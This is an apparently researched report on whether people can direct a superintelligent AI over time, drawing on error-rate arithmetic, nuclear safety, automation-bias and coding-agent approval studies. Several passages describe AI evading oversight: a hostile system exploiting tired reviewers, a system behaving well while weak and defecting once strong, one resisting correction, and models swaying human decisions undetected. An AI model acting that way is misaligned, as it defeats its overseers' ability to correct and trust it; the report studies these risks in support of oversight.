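# Whether human operators can direct superintelligent AI over time and plan for it in advance

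## What it would mean to direct a superintelligence and to plan for it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including persuasion, strategy and AI research. No publicly known system fits that description, but several large companies are trying to build one. Companies, governments and independent researchers have written plans for the years in which it might arrive. Many of these plans depend on two assumptions. The direction assumption is that imperfect operators can direct a superintelligence for a long period without serious error. Operators are the people and organisations with the authority and the means to instruct, correct or stop the system. The foresight assumption is that people can understand the arrival of superintelligence well enough, and early enough, to plan for it. Both assumptions are too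 vague to judge as stated, because they don't specify most of the conditions that would make them true or false.

### How far above human ability, and at what

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines a superintelligent AI as one that is far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task that leaves room for such superiority (tic-tac-toe does not). It need not be the most powerful mind that anyone could ever build. A large organisation does not qualify. Carlsmith cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example that if Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player.

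Ability also has several parts. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and sees the danger in systems that have high levels of all three. Even within intelligence, AI systems improve unevenly.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to the number theorist Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. One proof cannot settle that question, because it provides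 no evidence about the model's ability in persuasion or strategy.

In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

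The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. This makes the set harder for models than everyday questions are, so the results don't show that models are worse than people at simple things. People also made mistakes, answering the original versions of the questions correctly 90.8% of the time when working alone. The more useful finding is that, across 19 kinds of task, the ones people found hard tended to be the ones models found easy (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures.

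An operator cannot infer from a brilliant proof that a system will handle the easy parts of a job, or from a silly mistake that it is weak elsewhere. A model could outclass its operators at AI research or at finding security holes while still miscounting mugs. Carlsmith expects AI systems that fall short of full superintelligence but are strongly superhuman in several important areas, and so raise some of the same problems early. The capability gap, the difference in ability between the overseer and the system, therefore needs to be measured one field at a time. A plan that takes effect only when a system meets the full definition of superintelligence may come too late.

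### Instructing, overseeing, stopping and sharing aims

People who write about "controlling" AI often run together four things that can come apart.

Instructing a system means giving it a task and limits. Oversight means observing and judging its behaviour in order to approve it, correct it or stop it, and an operator can be good at the first and bad at the second. The Riemann proof shows how far oversight can get in favourable conditions. Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. People took longer to understand the proof. On 22 November Rubinstein released a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, but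 the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematics supplies an exact statement of success and a mechanical test for it, which operators of a superintelligence would seldom have. They would have neither, for example, if they instructed it to negotiate a good trade agreement.

Being able to stop a system is another separate matter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia. The patient's muscles work, but they send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know until too late when to use it. The opposite failure, closer to paralysis, occurs when an operator sees the trouble coming but has no working switch.

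Another question is whether the system shares its operators' aims. Carlsmith calls the most demanding version "complete alignment", in which an AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He does not think people need this to get the main benefits of superintelligence. They need something closer to corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to manipulate the people who make those decisions. A system with odd aims can still accept correction, while one with good aims can resist it if it calculates that those aims will fare better while it keeps running.

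Here, directing a system means setting its goals and limits and being able to change them later. This requires operators to be able to instruct, oversee and stop the system. All three are easier if the system shares its operators' aims, but operators who rely only on shared aims are trusting the system rather than directing it.

Carlsmith's term for failure, "loss of control", is narrower than a failure of direction, so a plan can prevent loss of control and still not keep humans directing AI. The term covers cases in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to seek, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. It leaves out voluntary transfers of power. A society that gave its companies, courts and armies to well-behaved AI systems, one convenient step at a time, would not have lost control in his sense, though its people might no longer be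 directing anything. Such a transfer of significant decision-making power, whether people choose it or drift into it, is usually called handover.

### Safe for how long

Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards for how long safety must last. "Near-term safety" means no loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences. "Permanent safety" means a world that is secure against loss of control forever. His definition of solving the alignment problem requires neither, only that someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely get their main benefits before any loss of control has occurred. He grants that a disaster could still be imminent at that point, because a less careful developer might cause it. Permanent safety seems to him the wrong goal, an attempt to "grip too hard" on the future.

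He is probably right that nobody alive can guarantee permanence. But the distinction can be used to criticize plans as well as defend them. Evidence that a company can supervise a system through two years of testing supports a claim about three decades only with a further argument about staff turnover, changes of government and successor systems, and plans often omit that argument.

### What the two assumptions have to specify

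Anyone who relies on the direction assumption needs to specify at least which operators it covers, over what period, and which errors count against it. The choice of operators matters because a claim that holds for one cautious laboratory may fail for the tenth firm to build a similar system, or for a government that seizes one. In this report, a serious error is a mistake by the operators that causes very large harm or removes their ability to correct later mistakes. The error is irrecoverable if they cannot regain direction afterwards. Operators who make small mistakes every week may still satisfy the assumption, provided that they notice and repair them.

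Foresight about superintelligence varies mainly in how detailed it is. A planner might need to know the year it will arrive, which dangerous abilities will come first, who will have them, or only that something of the sort is coming. Planning also depends heavily on warning time, the interval between clear evidence that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. In August 2026, after Claude had made progress on a related problem about primes, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. The statement was reasonable, but the proof came three months later. A planner who needed to know only that AI was becoming formidable at mathematics had ample notice, while one who needed to know the month of the proof had almost none. The quality of superintelligence forecasts is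 a separate and larger question.

The less operators can direct a superintelligence over time, the better they must plan for it in advance. Wiener had already seen this trade-off. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Operators who can interfere may start with a rough plan and correct it later.

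A plan has to be much more reliable if operators can't correct it later. Let *p* be the chance that a plan contains a flaw that will end in disaster unless someone repairs it, and *c* the chance that the operators find and repair such a flaw in time. The remaining risk is *p*(1 − *c*). If *p* is 20% and *c* is 95%, the risk is 1%. If the operators can't repair anything, *c* is zero, and the planners have to make *p* twenty times smaller to reach the same 1% risk, while planning for a kind of system that nobody has yet seen.

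The formula makes the planner's position look better than it is in one respect, though. The flaw may lie in the means of correction, in which case a bad plan and a failure to repair it occur together. Planners can leave a great deal for later, but they have to foresee that stopping and correcting will work on the eventual system. How much they need to plan in advance also depends on how fast AI improves. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which AI takes fifty years to pass from average human ability to beyond the ablest people. People could then test, reprogram and build institutions as they go, and detailed planning decades ahead would have little point. If the same change took a few months, they would have to rely almost entirely on what people had worked out beforehand.

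### From Wiener to Bostrom

Both questions predate the technology. Wiener argued against a popular belief that people must always be able to intervene in a machine and change its policy because they made it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried mainly about speed, because people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. This worry did not depend on machines being smarter than people, and he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. He also thought the wish for a perfect servant was incoherent, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

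In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could do the same in turn, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." His conclusion therefore depends on people being able to direct the machine, and his wording suggests that the machine itself will supply the method. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

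In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good but rejected his proviso. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought that human competitiveness made its arrival inevitable, leaving people free only to set the initial conditions. This is a bleak position for planners, who could not direct the machine later and would have to rely entirely on foresight.

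Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these remarks into a field of study. Bostrom distinguished methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its aims. He also argued that a system with bad aims might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong. If so, years of good behaviour under supervision are poor evidence of how a system will behave once it is strong, and people may get only one attempt at directing it.

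### The main answers

Some present-day writers think people can direct superintelligence lastingly if AI systems help them check and correct it. Others think this is feasible only for a limited period, during which people should work out what comes next. Aguirre argues that nobody can control such a system at all, and that people should build powerful but limited tools instead. Still others think lasting human control is undesirable even where it is feasible, either because AI systems may have moral claims of their own or because the humans in charge may be worse than the machines. Carlsmith takes that worry seriously but bets that it is better to be able to prevent rogue behaviour than not.

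The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that superintelligence in this sense is the wrong thing to plan for. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to find uses for it and rebuild their work around them, and because safety rules slow adoption in high-stakes settings. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to affect the world, which they say depends on the access people give it. People can restrict that access in many ordinary ways, such as audits, monitoring and narrow permissions. They doubt that AI will far outdo trained people at tasks like forecasting political events, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be.

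The Riemann proof is evidence against one part of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected few real intellectual fields in which AI would far surpass people, as it has in chess, and mathematics now looks like one. The proof is much weaker evidence against their account of slow adoption, since a proof needs no customers, permits or factories. If they are right about the pace, both assumptions become easier to meet, because operators will have time to notice mistakes and plans can be vague. However, someone would still have to run the audits and set the permissions competently for decades, which is a milder form of the direction assumption.

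Someone assessing a particular plan can sensibly begin by asking how rarely its operators may make a serious mistake. Without some figure for that, the assessor can't tell whether evidence about human supervision is good or bad for the plan. The next questions are how well people supervise automated systems over long periods, and then whether they can check and stop a system more capable than themselves, alone or with AI help. If they can, the assessor can ask whether they should stay in charge and for how long. Forecasts can wait until after that, because how much foresight a plan needs depends on how much its operators will be able to repair. The form of the plan and the rules around it depend on all of these answers.

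## How rarely the operators may make a serious mistake

The direction assumption becomes testable once someone specifies how many decisions the operators will make and how sure they want to be of avoiding a serious error in all of them. Let *p* now be the chance that a single decision ends in a serious error. If the decisions don't influence one another, the chance of making *n* of them without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

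Suppose a company's operators make 100 consequential decisions a day about a superintelligence, such as whether to connect it to a new network or act on its advice. That comes to 365,000 decisions in ten years. If each decision has a probability *p* of serious error, the chance of making *n* decisions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − *np* when *np* is small. For that chance to be 99%, *p* must be about 0.01 ÷ 365,000, or 3 in 100 million. A conscientious person who makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions would make one every ten days on average. The figure of 100 decisions a day is invented, but the allowable error rate is inversely proportional to it, so at ten a day *p* could be 3 in 10 million.

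### Checks that fail together

A sensible company would involve more than one person in each decision. Suppose three people judge every decision separately, each is wrong once in 1,000 times, and a bad decision goes through only if all three are wrong. Multiplying the three rates gives one failure in a billion decisions, which is nearly thirty times better than the target.

The multiplication is valid only if the three people's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that 5% of each person's mistakes have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading briefing they have all read. Each person is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, so a shared cause makes all three wrong together in 5 cases in 100,000. The chance that all three go wrong for separate reasons adds less than one in a billion.

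| Arrangement | Failures per decision | Expected in ten years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 365 | practically zero |
| Three people, unrelated mistakes | 1 in a billion | 0.0004 | 99.96% |
| Three people, 5% of mistakes shared | 5 in 100,000 | 18 | 1 in 84 million |
| The same, counting only irrecoverable failures (1 in 10,000 of them) | 5 in a billion | 0.002 | 99.8% |

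In the third row, adding a fourth checker, or many more, makes no difference if the same briefing misleads them too. The company would do better to look for what its checkers have in common, such as an employer, a deadline, a training course or a source of information about the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), also raises the possibility that institutions relying on the same models and infrastructure will fail together. AI checkers may share errors as well.

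In the last row, the operators still fail 18 times, but they almost certainly avoid an irrecoverable failure because only one failure in 10,000 is irrecoverable. If one in 100 were, the chance of avoiding all such failures would fall to 83%, and at one in ten it would be 16%. Nobody has measured this fraction for superintelligence, so anyone whose plan relies on a small fraction needs to justify it. Such a plan also makes a weaker claim than the direction assumption does, because it still allows 18 serious errors.

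The table is too pessimistic in treating the 365,000 decisions as independent, since a misleading briefing may stay in use for a month and spoil many decisions in a row. If failures came in bursts of 18, the company would expect about one burst in ten years and would have about a 37% chance of having none. That is much better than 1 in 84 million, but still a poor basis for a plan.

### Constant and falling risk

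The operators may have to avoid irrecoverable errors for much longer than ten years. If the risk of such an error stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), and it keeps shrinking towards zero after that. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every decade, the yearly risks for all future time add up to about 0.14. The chance of never having an irrecoverable error is then e^−0.14, or about 87%. Half of the total risk comes in the first ten years.

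For risk to keep falling like this, operators would have to discover why they had gone wrong and fix the cause, and the fix would have to survive changes of staff, owner and government. Their checks would have to improve faster than new systems became harder to check. Total risk also depends on the number of operators. If each firm halves its risk every decade while the number of firms doubles, the total stays at 1% a year. If the risk levels off at 0.1% a year instead of continuing to fall, the chance of getting through each later thousand years without a serious mistake is only 37%.

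How much it matters that the risk falls over time depends on how long a plan has to work. Over thirty years, roughly what Carlsmith means by "near-term safety", a constant annual risk of 1% gives a 74% chance of success, and a risk that keeps halving gives 88%. A promise of permanent safety depends almost entirely on the risk continuing to fall.

### What people manage in practice

Since the 1960s, engineers have tried to estimate how often people make mistakes, mostly for nuclear power plants, in a field called human reliability analysis. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst divides a job into small acts such as opening a valve, gives each an error rate, adjusts the rates for conditions such as stress,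 and combines them. A NASA review of human reliability methods noted that THERP treats people much like mechanical parts, with far less emphasis on how they think. Even so, the Space Shuttle's risk assessment used the screening version of THERP for about 80% of roughly 200 human events.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a base error rate, and adjusts that rate for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched some 25,000 papers to check the adjustments and found 180 with usable data. Being unfamiliar with a task can multiply the error rate by about 17, time pressure by about 11, and boredom by only about 1.4.

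These multipliers are maximums. To adjust for a condition that is only partly present, the analyst judges what share *a* of it applies and multiplies the base rate by (*m* − 1)*a* + 1, where *m* is the maximum multiplier. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* applies this formula to electrical work. If a task with a base rate of 1 mistake in 1,000 attempts is half as unfamiliar as it could be, the rate is multiplied by 9, and half the maximum time pressure multiplies it by another 6. The result is 54 in 1,000, or more than one in twenty. Directing the first superintelligence would be unfamiliar to everyone, and competition could easily make it hurried.

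HEART probably exaggerates here. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviews over two hundred papers that measured the effects of bad conditions both separately and together. In most of them, adding the separate effects predicted the combined result better than multiplying them did. Adding would give about 15 mistakes in 1,000 in the example. But the report also found that the combined effect of demands can be much larger once a person is near the limit of working memory. In one experiment it cites, time pressure raised students' error rate from 1.2% to 4.6% on easy puzzles and from 8.3% to 37.5% on hard ones.

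The same report collects the lowest error rates measured for trained people doing frequent tasks in good conditions. The rates are about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for noticing a signal or carrying out an action. Staff at German nuclear plants chose the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058. The rates are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for diagnosing a problem and around 1 in 100 for making decisions, though Xing and colleagues had few data on decisions. Operators of a superintelligence would spend most of their time diagnosing and deciding, and an error rate of 1 in 100 is over 300,000 times the calculated limit.

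These figures are rough. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors* describes a validation by Kirwan and colleagues of HEART, THERP and a third method. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate. But even an error of a hundred times would not close the gap.

The extra checks would therefore have to close most of it, and practitioners are wary of giving such checks too much credit. In its 2005 guide to good practice, the NRC suggests that analysts should not put the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident below about 1 in 100,000 without a special justification. Below that level, causes that nobody has modelled, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out. If the company's three checkers reached this floor on every decision, the expected number of failures in ten years would still be between three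 and four, and the chance of none would be less than 3%.

The guide also lists conditions that make one human failure likely to follow another: the same people are responsible for both actions, the actions come close together in time, people rely on the same cues and procedures, or the basis for one decision carries over into the next. With high dependence, the probability of a second failure after the first is 10% to 50%. Even for "low" dependence, THERP gives a probability of about 5%, so the 5% in the earlier example was not pessimistic.

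The company could reduce the number of dangerous decisions it makes. Suppose only 100 decisions in ten years could cause a serious error, and the rest are harmless or easy to reverse. A 99% chance of success then requires *p* to be about 1 in 10,000. One careful decision-maker who errs once in 100 times, with two reviewers who each miss a tenth of the errors that reach them, would just achieve that. A tenth is the lowest miss rate in the NRC's range for highly dependent reviewers, so this is ambitious but not absurd. The main difficulty is knowing in advance which 100 decisions are dangerous.

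### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Society already sets numerical limits on accidents involving other dangerous machines. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American limits of one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage. Certification standards for large airliners are much stricter about individual faults. A catastrophic fault should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

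The company's target of a 1% risk over ten years is about one in 1,000 per year, although it looks extreme when stated per decision. That annual risk is ten times the reactor limit, even though a superintelligence might do much more damage than a reactor. Matching the reactor limit would require a *p* of about 3 in a billion. The aircraft fatality figure would be a bad model because a superintelligence may run day and night, and a risk of one in 100,000 per hour would then add up to about 8% a year.

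Engineers can justify such low failure rates for a reactor or an aeroplane partly because they have failure records for pumps and engines and can test these parts thousands of times. Nobody has comparable records for the people who would direct a superintelligence.

### The nuclear record

An organisation might be more or less reliable than its members' error rates suggest. *Human Reliability Analysis* (French et al., 2009) concluded that no method combines what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations into an overall estimate of risk. Two schools of social scientists have instead used case studies to examine how reliable organisations are.

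The sociologist Charles Perrow began one of them with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, however hard people try, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may even make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

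The other school began with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, members train constantly and back each other up, and junior people may halt an operation when they see something wrong.

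The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a favourable case for the Berkeley school, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to fear an accident. Sagan found many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

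The case most relevant to the calculation happened in January 1968, when a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The crew had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of its signal meant an attack. The bomber was meant to be a second safeguard, but if it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, which would have looked like an attack.

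Sagan sided with Perrow. He also found that the organisations learned poorly from their near misses, because officers had reasons to hide them or present them as proof that the safeguards worked. This counts against any plan that assumes its risk will fall with experience.

La Porte objected that his school had never promised freedom from accidents. It had described how a few unusual organisations perform so well and what that requires. This is a fair reply, and the two sides are closer than their debate suggests. They disagree mainly about how far effort can reduce the risk, and the absence of an accidental nuclear war can't settle that. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of no such war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb would have been 46%. At almost 4% a year, it would still have been 5%.

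People have recovered from many errors, but they often had other instruments to check or a few minutes to see that a reported missile had not landed. Aircraft carrier crews became reliable by repeating the same operations thousands of times with quick, obvious feedback. The first operators of a superintelligence would start without that practice, and their attention and skill might fade as the system took over more of the work.

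### When the system can look for weak points

The discussion so far treats mistakes as accidents, but a superintelligence with aims of its own could look for a tired reviewer or a badly worded rule and exploit it when making a request. The average error rate would then be a poor guide to the risk. Engels and colleagues model such contests with the chess rating formula, in which the overseer's chance of success depends on the difference between its rating and the system's. An overseer rated 400 points below the system wins about 9% of the time.

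In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) shows that even when an AI makes very few errors, one of them can make its final answer wrong. He imagines asking an AI whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The AI repeatedly splits the range in half until it only has to judge whether individual numbers are prime. If its only mistake is about the number 1, the final answer is wrong, and a spot check of one random number will miss the mistake 7,999 times out of 8,000. Christiano was writing about the errors of learning systems, not of their operators, but a human checker who fails at one crucial point creates the same problem. He prefers designs that survive a small number of errors, even if those errors come at the worst possible moment.

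A hostile system that searched for weak points would most undermine the assumption about recovery. In the table, 18 failures were tolerable because only one in 10,000 was irrecoverable. That rate assumes failures happen at random. If a hostile system could make one failure in ten irrecoverable, the chance of avoiding any irrecoverable failure would drop from 99.8% to 16%, even if the system caused no additional mistakes.

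A cooperative superintelligence, however, would catch its operators' mistakes. If it caught 99% of them, the expected number of failures over the decade would drop from 18 to about 0.2, and an irrecoverable failure would be extremely unlikely. This is a good but incomplete reply, and perhaps the main reason to hope that operators with ordinary human error rates could succeed.

But the operators would have to know that the system was cooperative. A fault in its training could be another shared cause, making it hostile and also stopping it from reporting their mistakes. Suppose they are 95% sure that it is cooperative. The 5% chance that it is hostile, multiplied by an 84% chance of an irrecoverable failure if it is, gives a risk of about 4% over ten years. Almost none of the total risk comes from the case in which the system cooperates. Better evidence about the system's aims would reduce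 the risk, and so would limiting what it could gain from any single mistake. If a hostile system could make only one failure in 100 irrecoverable, the total would fall to about 0.8%.

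## How well people supervise automated systems over long periods

A company with 100 dangerous decisions to make in ten years could just reach a 99% chance of success if two reviewers each missed no more than a tenth of the errors that reached them. Psychologists have studied people in similar jobs since the 1940s, and the participants have usually missed much more than a tenth.

### Watching for something rare

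During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step every second and, twelve times in each half hour, jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. As Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour. The jumps were easy to see, so the misses came from lapses in attention.

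People do even worse when what they are looking for rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

People are worse at catching a machine's failures when it is dependable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

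Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is hard to avoid in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People cannot watch well for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state, which people who have only been watching tend to lack. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared when they have to act. Bainbridge added that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if a computer makes the decisions because people are not good enough at them, since people then cannot tell whether its decisions are right.

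### Accepting the machine's answer

Even supervisors who are paying attention may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence, such as their own instruments, shows it is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The researchers told them that the instruments were always right but the aid was not. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

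Experience does not reliably prevent people from acting on false alarms. In an earlier simulator study of 25 airline pilots by the same group, nearly all the pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other indicators were normal. Many later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there. A follow-up with students found that crews of two made about as many of these errors as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer may not fix the problem.

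Incorrect AI ratings can also mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

These experiments lasted hours at most, and the participants knew that nobody would die. Real stakes might make people more careful. But the researchers also set the systems to make errors far more often than a mature system would, which should have made the errors easier to catch.

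### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, often asking for permission first. Millions of these requests show how people supervise AI in ordinary work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people supervise the agent. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval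 fatigue.

If the company's two reviewers each missed 86% of errors instead of 10%, about three-quarters of the decision-maker's mistakes would get past both, even if their lapses were unrelated. With one mistake in 100 decisions, the chance of getting through all 100 dangerous decisions without an uncaught mistake would fall from 99% to 47%.

The comparison is harsh on the testers, who were working on a dummy project and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing human approvals with an automated check. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully about a few large decisions than about a stream of small ones.

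Users require approvals less often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Over the same period, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This approach is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but poor for one that can do irreversible harm in a single step.

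The agent's output can also mislead the reviewer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepMind's finding that models could sway human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

### Whether supervisors lose their skill

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked at 1,443 examinations done without the AI, comparing those from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

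This was not a randomised trial, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may explain the fall instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

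A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. These results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one. However, the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it.

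Studies of programmers mostly concern learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn.

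In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program just after the session, compared with 48% of those who used AI. Someone who cannot remember a line of a program minutes after submitting it probably did not check it closely.

The harm is not universal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, who gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant. That group scored higher than the rest on an unaided test, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked the assistant for explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite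 competitions.

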